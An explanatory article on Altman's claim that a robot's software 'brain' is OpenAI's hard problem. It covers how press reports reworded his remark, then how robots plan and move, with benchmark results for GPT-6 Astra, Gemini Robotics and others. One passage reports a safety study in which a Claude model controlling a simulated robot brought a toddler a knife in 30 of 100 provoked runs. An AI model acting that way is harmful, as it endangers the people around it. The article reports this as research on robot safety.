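# Altman's claim that the robot "brain," not the body, is OpenAI's hard problem

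## What Altman said about the brain and the body

OpenAI plans to build a humanoid robot, as Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPENG already do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the plan in the late summer of 2026 and added that the robot's "brain" mattered more than the details of its design. By October, the press had turned this into a claim that the brain is harder to build than the body.

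"Brain" here means all the software that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into motor commands. "Body" means the physical parts: frame, motors, hands, sensors, battery and wiring. The software that keeps a robot upright is therefore part of the brain, although it has little in common with a chatbot.

### The podcast remark

Altman made the remark on Sources, a podcast hosted by the journalist Alex Heath. In Sources' *Trailer*, Heath announced the launch episode for Tuesday 1 September 2026 and named robots among its subjects. The episode, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, is open only to paying subscribers. Most people learned of the remark from reporters who quoted a sentence or two of it, and those quotations are the source for its exact wording.

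Two reports together suggest how the exchange went. According to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, Altman was asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers. He answered "Both", and said, "We will definitely do a humanoid. We will do other form factors as well." (A form factor is a machine's overall shape and size.) A Chinese news brief of 3 September, 钛媒体's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人*, adds that Altman thought not every robot needed a human shape, and that OpenAI would design other shapes where the human one brought no real advantage, as with data-center robots. According to the brief, he then said that the robot's form is not the most important thing and that the brain is what really counts.

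In the English quotation that spread most widely, Altman calls design details "less important than really figuring out ... the brain that makes the robot work". In either version, he was saying that the robot's shape, such as whether it has legs or wheels, matters less than whether its software can do the job. He was not, in those words, comparing the software with the labor of making motors, gears and hands that work, which would be a much more contentious comparison.

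Altman did defend the human shape, according to IT之家's *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑”* (2026), saying that it makes sense to match the human form because people designed the world for people. Doors, keyboards and hand tools, for example, are all made for human bodies.

### How "less important" became "more difficult"

Many readers saw Altman's remarks reported as new in October. On 17 October Engadget published an article by Parvez (2026), *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*, with a headline to the effect that the body is not the real challenge. Its summary line attributes to Altman the view that creating the brain is "more difficult than building the robots themselves". IT之家's report came out the next day. On 19 October, when the podcast was nearly seven weeks old, a Qatari news agency story in Gulf Times, *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026), presented the plan as newly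 confirmed.

"More difficult" is Engadget's paraphrase. IT之家, whose report follows Engadget's closely, printed Altman's sentence in translation, and the comparison there is one of importance. (The Chinese is a little stronger than the English: the design questions are "far" less important.)

Before Engadget, Humanoid.guide had written in early September that Altman considered intelligence "the harder problem", and Koetsier's *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* had called the brain "the toughest nut to crack". These reports are not independent, because Koetsier wrote about the podcast for Forbes, which Humanoid.guide lists as a source. The "harder" version therefore probably goes back to Koetsier, within days of the episode. Koetsier may have been condensing something Altman said elsewhere in the conversation, but the sentences that Humanoid.guide, 钛媒体 and IT之家 put in quotation marks don't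 compare the difficulty of the brain and the body. The verb "figure out" does imply that the brain is an unsolved problem, since people figure out what they do not yet know how to do, but the remark leaves open whether the body is solved.

The October coverage also listed what a capable humanoid must do: make sense of what its cameras and sensors pick up, interpret an instruction, plan how to carry it out, coordinate its limbs, and correct itself when something unexpected happens. The list appears to be the reporter's, since IT之家 neither puts it in quotation marks nor attributes it to Altman. The same is true of the example that follows, a robot picking up a mug.

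### The TIME and Fortune interviews

The commitment to build a humanoid slightly predates the podcast. TIME published Heath's (2026) article, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, on 26 August. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* summarized the article as saying that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids and that Altman believed everyone should eventually have a personal robot. Another summary, eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, lists humanoids among OpenAI's ambitions, along with custom chips, large data centers, consumer hardware and possibly brain-computer interfaces. Heath both wrote the article and hosts the podcast, and "definitely" appears in both, so the two may draw on the same conversations. The comparison between brain and design, however, comes from the podcast.

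Altman also told Fortune, according to IT之家, that he expected an impressive demonstration in 2027 but that robots would not be out on the streets for several more years. He probably said this in the hour-long interview behind Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears, IPO timing in new Fortune interview* (2026). Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, met Altman on Friday 11 September and published the video the next day. Her accompanying text is about the dangers of AI and OpenAI's stock-market listing and does not mention robots, so if the remark comes from this interview, it is in the video.

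In October, Ubergizmo reported this under the headline *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026). "Debut" overstates it, because a company can give a good demonstration with a single machine, a prepared room and several attempts. Humanoid.guide noted, citing Forbes, that OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. In the quoted remark, Altman does not attribute the years between a demonstration and robots on the street to either the brain or the body. The remark is evidence only that he considers the whole machine far from ready.

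### Three readings of the claim

The remark and its paraphrases run together at least three different claims:

- *The difficulty reading:* the brain is the harder research problem.
- *The importance reading:* the brain matters more to what the robot can do, and so to what it is worth.
- *The order reading:* a company should work out the brain first and turn to the body afterwards.

None of these follows from the others. A part can matter a great deal without being the hard part. A walking robot needs a battery, for example, but a company can buy one. Difficulty also doesn't determine the order of work. A robot's brain learns partly from records of physical action, such as what the robot attempted, how hard it gripped, and what moved as a result. Humanoid.guide makes this point in favor of OpenAI owning its robots. If this is right, then the harder the brain is, the stronger the reason to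 have bodies early, because the bodies produce the data.

The readings also require different evidence. One useful test of difficulty is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely. If a robot fails to load a dishwasher under its own software but succeeds with a person at the controls, the body was evidently good enough and the brain was the problem. If the person fails too, the problem may be the body or the remote controls. Importance can be tested by comparing how much more a robot accomplishes after a software upgrade alone with how much more it accomplishes after a hardware upgrade alone. The order reading is about strategy, and the evidence for it is the record of companies that started with the brain or with the body.

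Altman's quoted words support the reading that the brain is more important, but only more important than the robot's shape and design details. The paraphrases and a hint in the words "figuring out" support the reading that the brain is harder, which may be true whether or not he said it. The reading about order comes from what he said about OpenAI's first attempt at robots, more than two years before the podcast.

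### Why OpenAI gave up robots the first time

OpenAI's early robotics team was known mainly for training a robot hand in simulation and then having it handle a Rubik's Cube. The company closed the team and turned to language models. Altman explained why on a podcast with Bill Gates in early 2024. "We started robots too early", he said, as quoted that March in the Associated Press article *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024). He said the team was "dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons", which distracted from the company's other work, and that OpenAI realized over time that "what we really first needed was intelligence and cognition", which it could then adapt to the physical world.

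Altman's two complaints were about the robot's hardware and training tools, not its intelligence. Tendons, in a robot hand, are the cables that pull the fingers, so a breaking tendon is a fault in the body. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, so that the robot's software can practice without wearing out a real machine. A bad simulator teaches the software habits that fail on the real robot. These problems were slowing the project down, and the lesson Altman took was to work on intelligence. That lesson is defensible, but his account does little to support the idea that the body is the easy part, and the breaking tendons are, if anything, evidence against it.

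Other accounts of the closure make it look more like a decision about resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* says OpenAI thought it could reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outdoes people at most kinds of work) faster without robots, and that data for training robots was too scarce. Altman returned to the subject in a July 2026 interview with the YouTube channel Relentless, translated into Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026). In that interview, the closure is one of several times OpenAI dropped one project to concentrate on another. It gave up robots when GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, got under way, and it gave up the video generator Sora when coding agents took off. Sora was not bad, on this account, but coding agents mattered more. If the robot decision was of the same kind, it reflected what else OpenAI could do with its researchers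 and computers at the time, and is only weak evidence about how a robot company should divide its efforts.

Sources disagree on the year OpenAI closed its robotics team. The Decoder gives 2020, while Humanoid.guide, relying on Forbes, gives 2021. For the decision itself, 2020 is the better date because it fits Altman's own account. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and a project that made way for GPT-3 is unlikely to have continued into 2021. The later date can be explained by the closure becoming public in July 2021, well after the team had stopped.

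For a while OpenAI's dealings matched the order reading quite closely. In 2024 it invested in the robot maker Figure and agreed to build AI models for Figure's humanoids, supplying part of the brain for another company's body. Figure ended the collaboration in February 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had by then begun to rebuild its own robotics team. Altman says the new team grew out of a research program on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh, which also took in the Sora staff.

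OpenAI is already working on the body in its new effort. On a podcast earlier in 2026, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Altman said that the company would even make its own actuators, the units that move a robot's joints. Ticong reports in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* that Altman advertised in May for engineers, whose work would include manufacturing robots as well as programming them. So "cognition first" describes what OpenAI did between 2020 and 2024. By the time Altman spoke with Heath, the company was working on both brain and body, and one can fairly read "the brain matters more" as a statement of emphasis within that program.

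Altman expects robots to work in industrial infrastructure and manufacturing before they reach homes, Humanoid.guide reported. In the Relentless interview, he named robots alongside chips, energy and data centers as constraints on making AI plentiful and cheap. A robot that helps build data centers doesn't need to look like a person, which may be why shape seemed secondary to him.

### A robot picks up a mug

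In the mug example from the October coverage, someone asks a robot standing at a table to pick up a mug of coffee. The robot has to recognize the mug, find the handle, estimate a grip and lift with the right force.

It begins with its *sensors*. Cameras supply images, gauges in the joints measure the angle of each one, and some hands have sensors in the fingertips that register pressure. These readings, together with the request, go to a *policy*, a trained function that takes what the robot senses and returns what it should do next. In symbols:

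a = π(o, g)

Here o is the observation (the current sensor readings), g is the goal, π is the policy and a is the action. The action is usually a list of numbers, such as a target angle for every joint. The list is long because a robot has many *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways its joints can move. An elbow that only bends has one, a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and rotates has three, and a whole humanoid has dozens.

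The numbers then go to the *actuators*. An actuator is a motor with its gearing, sensing and cooling, and it moves one joint toward its target. The arm shifts a little, the sensors take new readings, and the policy computes another action. This cycle, called the *control loop*, repeats many times a second until the arm has lifted the mug. The brain often consists of several such functions, with a slow one choosing the next step and faster ones moving the limbs, but each takes in readings and sends out commands.

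The robot needs the loop because it cannot know everything in advance. Take the grip. If two fingers press on opposite sides of the mug, each with force N, friction can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is a number for how well the fingers hold on the surface. To lift a mug of mass m the robot therefore needs

N ≥ mg / (2μ)

with g now standing for gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For a full mug of 0.4 kilograms and a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with about 3.9 newtons, roughly the weight of the mug itself. If the glaze is wet and μ drops to 0.25, the requirement doubles. A camera gives only a rough idea of how full the mug is and almost none of how slippery it is. So the policy has to start from a guess, lift, notice any slip and press harder.

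The correction also has to come in time. An object in free fall drops half of 9.8 times t squared meters in t seconds. If the loop runs 50 times a second, a mug that slips out of the grip falls about 2 millimeters before the next reading. At 5 times a second, it falls about 20 centimeters, which is too far for a correction to prevent a spill.

Suppose the mug falls. The policy may have chosen too weak a grip, which is a fault in the brain. The fault may also be in the body, if the fingertips had no sensor that could detect the slip or the actuators tightened too slowly. A tester who records only the *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, counts each case as one failure and can't tell from that whether the brain or the body caused it.

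## From camera images and a request to a list of steps

The upper layer of a robot's brain has to turn a request and camera images into a list of steps that the rest of the brain can carry out. A request for a mug leaves little to decide, but if asked to "clear the table," the robot has to work out which objects are dishes, where they go, and whether a vase of flowers counts as clutter. This is the closest part of the robot's brain to what a chatbot already does, so it is the part OpenAI could most easily build from its existing models.

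### From pixels to places

Suppose the table holds two plates, a glass, a fork, a vase and a cereal box, with a second fork hidden behind the box.

A camera image is a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue light fell on each point, or pixel. A neural network cuts the grid into small squares and converts each square into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Training arranges the vectors so that squares showing similar things get similar numbers. The network also turns the words of the request into vectors, then adjusts every vector, layer by layer, using the others. The vectors for squares along the rim of a plate come to encode that the squares belong to one object, that the object is a plate, and that the request probably concerns it. A network that takes in images and text and answers in text is a *vision-language model*. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's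 Gemini are all vision-language models.

Roboticists call linking words to things in view *grounding*. A grounded answer is a label with a location, such as "plate, 412 pixels across and 230 down". But a correct label doesn't specify how to handle the object. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes tests of four general models on RoboColiseum, a platform for simulated robots. In one test, a model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to grip the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

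A pixel gives a direction but no distance, and the arm needs both. Some cameras measure depth directly. Others use two lenses set side by side and compare the images, much as two eyes do. If the lenses are a distance B apart, each with focal length f (measured in pixels), and the plate shifts by d pixels between the two images, then its distance is

Z = fB / d

With f = 600 pixels and B = 6 centimeters, a plate one meter away shifts by 36 pixels. A one-pixel error in that shift changes the estimated distance by nearly 3 centimeters, while the same error in the plate's sideways position changes the estimate by under 2 millimeters. A 3-centimeter error hardly matters for deciding which plate to fetch first, but it is far too large for sliding that plate between the prongs of a dishwasher rack.

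General models can also guess depth from a single picture, often well enough, using perspective and the usual sizes of familiar objects. When the RoboColiseum testers withheld depth readings, the success rate fell from 90% to 80%, according to 新智元.

### Writing the list and rewriting it

Once it has placed the objects, the model can write its list:

1. Carry the glass to the counter beside the sink.
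2. Carry the two plates there.
3. Carry the fork there.
4. Put the cereal box in the cupboard.
5. Look at the table again.

The last step lets the model compare a new image with the request and add a step if something remains to be done. Lifting the cereal box exposes the second fork, which did not appear in any image when the model wrote the list. A robot that ran only the first four steps would leave that fork behind and report the job done.

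Suppose someone moves the glass to the windowsill while the robot is busy with the plates. The stored position is now wrong, and a robot that relies on it will reach for a glass that isn't there. The model has to detect that the glass has gone, look for it, and then decide whether the task still includes it. Arguably it doesn't, because the request was to clear the table and the glass is no longer on it.

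Both cases depend on memory, because a robot that walks to the sink loses sight of the table. Researchers at Caltech and Stanford built a system called HomeBody to give that memory to GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI released in September 2026. HomeBody stores selected camera views as the robot moves around, according to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026). In one video, someone asks a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, for medicine that is out of sight. The system uses its stored views to work out which drawer to open, and the robot fetches the medicine. The researchers sped the video up a lot. The robot also did not rummage for the medicine, so finding a fork that no camera had seen would have been a harder test.

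The robot can also move a camera to get a better view. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team asked the model to put a flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so the camera on that wrist could not see the mouth of the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. On a robot with one arm, it never got that view, and the flower ended up beside the vase. The team points out that people who teleoperate robots to record training examples rarely move a camera like this, because they watch the scene with their own eyes.

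A record of what the robot has already tried also matters. RoboColiseum tested a model on four layouts of a task that involved putting a block into a box. The model completed all four with its history available, but only two without it. In the two it failed, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failing movement at the box.

### SayCan's two scores

An early and influential way to produce such a list was SayCan, which Google researchers published in 2022. Their robot had a fixed menu of skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". A language model scored each skill by how likely its description was as the next step toward the request. A second function, trained on robot experience, scored how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot then ran the skill with the highest product:

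score(skill) = p(skill is a sensible next step | request, steps so far) × p(skill succeeds | current situation)

Suppose the language model scores "wipe the table" at 0.6 and "pick up the plate" at 0.3. If no sponge is in reach, the chance of success might be 0.05 for wiping and 0.9 for picking up the plate. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the plate. It then repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

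The second score was necessary because SayCan's language model received no images. It had learned what people generally do with dirty tables, but it had no information about the table in front of the robot. Today's vision-language models take images as input, which removes that problem, but the fixed menu is still a limitation. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a similar approach tested at the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra chose among ready-made movements by reading text descriptions of them, and succeeded 25% of the time on a simple object-selection test. When Astra instead steered the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder version of the test, at about $5 an attempt.

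### Google DeepMind's planner and actor

Google DeepMind replaced the menu of prebuilt skills with a second neural network. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced two models. One, Gemini Robotics-ER, answers questions about objects, space and actions in the physical world, which the company calls embodied reasoning. The other is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Because the instruction is in ordinary language, the planner can give the instruction "put the fork in the left-hand tray" without anyone having built a skill for it in advance.

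The division of labor became sharper with version 1.5 in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described an ER model that writes detailed multi-step plans and an action model that carries them out. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) explains that ER 1.5 can call the action model the same way it calls Google Search or a developer's own function. A robot sorting rubbish could therefore look up the local recycling rules before it touched anything.

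The July 2026 version put more weight on checking. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 as observing the room, working out the steps, passing them to the action model and tracking progress until the task is done. These jobs last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. ER 2 processes continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. Google used the same division of work in its Mercedes-Benz factory trial that November, with the ER model following the overall workflow and the action model moving the arms and hands (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

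Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, give test results for the planner alone. In the first test, the model estimates from video frames how far along a task is, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, better than the other models Google tried. Random guessing would score about 20% if the bands were equally common. Some of the misses are presumably by one band and do little harm, but a planner that can't reliably distinguish a half-cleared table from a nearly cleared one will sometimes stop early.

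In the second test, the model must identify exactly when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. At a pouring rate of 30 milliliters a second, that is about 29 milliliters of coffee too much or too little. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models compared at reading instruments, at detecting success and failure, and on ERQA, a set of questions about space and action. All of these results come from Google's tests of its own product.

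Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with the previous version, ER 1.6, in a way that bears directly on whether planning is the weak part. They had each version direct an action model on a real robot, an action model in simulation, and a human teleoperator. ER 2 did better with all three. The result with the teleoperator is the most informative. A person seldom fumbles a plate for lack of skill, so that improvement must come mainly from better instructions and better checking.

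Checking seems to matter more than planning when a general model directs an action model. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the research team combined Astra with an action model called π0.5 on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks for robot arms. These were the success rates:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra names the steps, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
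| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8% |
| The same kind of review, plus notes that Astra made from recorded demonstrations | 54.2% |

Adding a planner that only handed out steps did not help. The gain came when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. But the last arrangement used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) as the one above it.

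### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

The broadest recent test of general models on a humanoid is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

The models worked through a coding-agent harness, software that lets a language model write a program, run it, read the result and try again. For each task, a model first got five practice episodes in different scenes. It could keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. Each scored run started from a fresh copy of the files, so nothing a model learned in one scene could help it in the next.

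Of the 100 episodes (ten tasks with ten scenes each), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. On the benchmark's scale, which gives partial credit for unfinished work, the three scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Astra's 39 failed episodes therefore earned about 26 points out of 100 on average, so in many of them it completed part of the task before failing.

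Success varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package on the way. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in the dishwasher task, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. Astra's other 21 successes came from the 50 episodes of the remaining five tasks: playing a checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, and the dishwasher.

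The perfect walking scores almost certainly depend heavily on software beneath the language models. After its red team ran its own robot experiments, Anthropic concluded that today's leading models cannot control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they did real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Keeping a two-legged robot upright takes far more corrections per second than a language model can issue. So although the navigation result is good evidence that the models can choose a route around packages, it is very weak evidence that they can make a robot walk.

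The failed tasks required little planning. The dishwasher task was to put one dish from the table into the rack, which takes only a few simple steps. The abacus task required the model to read the beads, do a sum and work out which beads to move, and Astra got it right every time. If listing the steps were the hard part, the dishwasher task would probably have been easier than the abacus task. However, the test doesn't isolate the upper layer, since the models also directed the arms and hands.

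### Where the upper layer breaks

Small distances are a problem even before the robot touches anything. *UniLM-Nav* (2026) used a vision-language model to direct a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to position itself at an office table, and ran each of four tasks ten times. The robot did well when it only had to identify the right object and how to approach it, but worse when the request included phrases like "the bottom-left corner of the table".

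Handling tests show a similar gap. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that, on real robots, the model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed to insert a plug in all 11. Inserting a plug takes more precision than putting a block into a bowl, where an error of a few centimeters doesn't matter.

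A plan also has to account for the robot's own body. The same research team put Astra in a simulated apartment and asked it to make breakfast. Astra planned for the gripper and the refrigerator handle but not for the rest of the robot. It opened the refrigerator and held the door with one hand, but from where the robot stood, the open door blocked its other arm from the bacon. When it let go to reach in, the door swung shut.

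Contact is a different kind of problem because the camera may not show the relevant fact. In a RoboDojo task that involved hanging mugs on pegs, a mug's handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, and Astra took this as proof that the mug was hanging. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. A person would feel the weight come off the hand if the mug were hanging. Touch sensors may not be the only remedy, though. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson recalls his surprise that the company Physical Intelligence had robots inserting keys and spreading peanut butter without force sensing. The robots had learned from many recorded demonstrations. This suggests that a planner may do best to leave contact to a policy trained for the movement.

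The model is also slow, and the simulators in most of these tests stop the clock while it works out its answer. The standard RoboDojo episode allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, and Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. On a real Unitree G1, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one handling trial took more than an hour. When the research team let the clock run in the simulated apartment, Astra watched an egg fry and correctly concluded that it should turn off the burner once the egg had set. It reached that decision in 8 seconds but didn't turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

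*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes such delays to the models' slow reasoning and the internet connection, and predicts that engineers will overcome them. Faster models would certainly save the egg. Keeping a robot balanced is a much more distant goal. 机器之心 reports that when someone connected Astra directly to a four-legged robot that needed 50 commands a second, it lasted 5 seconds.

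### Whether planning has become the easier part

General models can fairly clearly write the list of steps. On RoboColiseum, they beat policies built specifically for robots at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a dedicated policy called Paimon at general handling, which included opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the four overall at 76.28%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%, a difference too small to mean much. The models had learned most of what they needed to know about tables and dishes from text and pictures, so the companies did not have to teach it to them with robot data.

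It is less clear for the rest of the upper layer, which involves detecting what has changed and whether a step has worked. In the simulated apartment, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, turned to carrying fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It had no difficulty choosing its next step, but it lost track of what it had already done.

Models also fail to apply some of what they know in words to what they see. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, the smallest-tier model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to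 provoke failures, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it is evidence against assuming that a model that gives good advice about a kitchen can also control a robot in one.

The comparison is also changing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks, ranked two general models first and second in November, ahead of every system designed for robot control. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months after a year without measurable progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. One of the tasks was to find a marker hidden behind something else. So general models are catching up in movement too. Williams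 (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects this with Astra's unusual skill at building three-dimensional models on a computer.

Researchers disagree about what this means for the software under the planner. HomeBody's developers argue that a trained action model between the planner and the robot's basic motor control is no longer necessary, because a general model can call on a library of reusable motions instead. Google still trains a separate action model. Results so far favor Google's approach for delicate work. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra alone with Astra working alongside learned policies and controllers, and the combinations did better overall in several of the handling studies. In some successful runs, Astra contributed by moving the robot into a position from which the learned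 policy could finish the job.

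## From steps to arm and hand movements

A person can follow the instruction "Carry the fork to the counter," but a robot arm needs a target angle for each joint, many times a second, until the fork gets there. A vision-language-action model can produce those angles from the camera images, the current joint angles and one step of the plan. Some of the best-documented models of this kind come from Physical Intelligence, which made π0.5, the action model in the RoboDojo tests.

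### Planning the next second

In the mug example, the policy returned one action at a time. Physical Intelligence's models return an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, and they draw it from a probability distribution:

p(a₁, a₂, …, a_H | o, g)

This is the probability of the next H actions, given the observation o and the instruction g. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the first model in the series, which uses H = 50. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. Each action is a list of up to 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down.

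The model needs to output a distribution because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the fork, and half the people who recorded examples reached around it on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output a single path with the smallest average squared error will output the midpoint of the two paths, which goes through the vase. A distribution can give each path a probability of one half, and sampling from it yields one path or the other. Sampling a whole chunk of actions at once also helps, since a policy that sampled a new action 50 times a second could keep switching between left and right.

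The drawback is that the robot doesn't respond to new images while it carries out the chunk. Robots that run π0 at 50 commands a second complete 25 actions before they switch to a new chunk, so they can respond to new images only every half second. A mug that slips just after an update can fall 1.2 meters in that time. The motors' own controllers keep pulling each joint toward its target, but they don't receive any information about the mug. Black and colleagues tried merging overlapping chunks, but this made the policy worse.

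### Movements written as text

An earlier approach was RT-2, a vision-language model that Google trained to generate robot actions directly and announced in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics to GPT-3's for language models.

RT-2 and its successors output actions as tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. The designers divide each joint's range into numbered bins, and the model outputs the number of a bin. This lets the model keep predicting the next token, as it already does, and use what it learned from the web about forks and counters.

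Tokens are less convenient for fine or fast movement. If 256 bins cover a full turn of a shoulder joint, each bin is 1.4 degrees wide, which is about 1.5 centimeters at the end of a 60-centimeter arm. Designers can use narrower bins, or have the model output small changes in position instead of absolute angles. Speed is harder to fix. For a robot with 14 joints and grippers in total, a one-second chunk of 50 actions contains 700 numbers. With one token per number, a model that generates 100 tokens a second would need 7 seconds to produce it.

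Black and colleagues compared π0 with OpenVLA, a token-based model with 7 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained OpenVLA on the same data and ran each model ten times on each of five tasks: folding a shirt, clearing a table (an easy and a hard version), bagging groceries, and taking toast out of a toaster. π0 scored highest on all five and was nearly perfect on the shirt and the easy table. A version of π0 trained for no longer than OpenVLA also beat it.

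The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokens, because OpenVLA also outputs only one action at a time. Black and colleagues also built a small relative of π0, which had 470 million parameters and did not start from a pretrained vision-language model. It too outperformed OpenVLA in the same test. On these tasks, the form of the output seems to have mattered more than the model's size or general knowledge.

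Physical Intelligence's later models still learn to predict a tokenized version of each movement during training, because this gives the large network a steadier training signal. A smaller network then produces the continuous movements that the robot carries out. General models such as GPT-6 Astra output everything as tokens, including their robot commands.

### From noise to a movement

π0 produces its chunks by *flow matching*. The method starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. It is a variant of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

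To train the network, take one number from a recorded movement, such as an elbow angle, and call it a. Draw a random number e, the noise. Then pick a value t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

x = t·a + (1 − t)·e

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded angle. (Here t measures how far the mixing has gone and has nothing to do with the clock.) The network receives x and t, along with the observation and the instruction, but not a or e. Training adjusts it so that its output v comes as close as possible to

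a − e

which is the distance and direction from the noise to the recorded angle. Black and colleagues print this difference the other way round, but the rule they give for generating movements requires a − e.

On the robot there is no recorded angle to aim for. The model draws fresh noise as its first x and then applies the following rule ten times, with t rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

new x = x + 0.1·v

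Suppose the noise for the elbow is −0.5 radians and the correct angle in this situation is 0.3 radians. A well-trained network outputs v = 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8, so each of the 10 steps adds 0.08. The value is −0.42 after one step, −0.10 after five, and 0.30 after ten. The elbow does not move during these steps, and only the final 0.30 goes to the actuator as a target. The network performs the same calculation for every joint in all 50 actions at once, so it needs 10 passes where a token model might need 700.

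This example had only one right answer, but with the vase in the way there are two. Suppose an angle of 0.3 leads around it on the right and −0.3 on the left, and both are equally common in the recordings. Because x could have come from either kind of recording, the network's best output is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. With noise from a standard normal distribution, the probability that a mixture of x = 0.1 came from the right-hand path is 53% at t = 0.5 and 99.5% at t = 0.9. The early steps therefore move toward the middle, and the later ones toward one side. From x = 0.1 at t = 0.9, the last step ends at 0.297, almost exactly on the right-hand path. Some other starting noise leads to the left-hand path.

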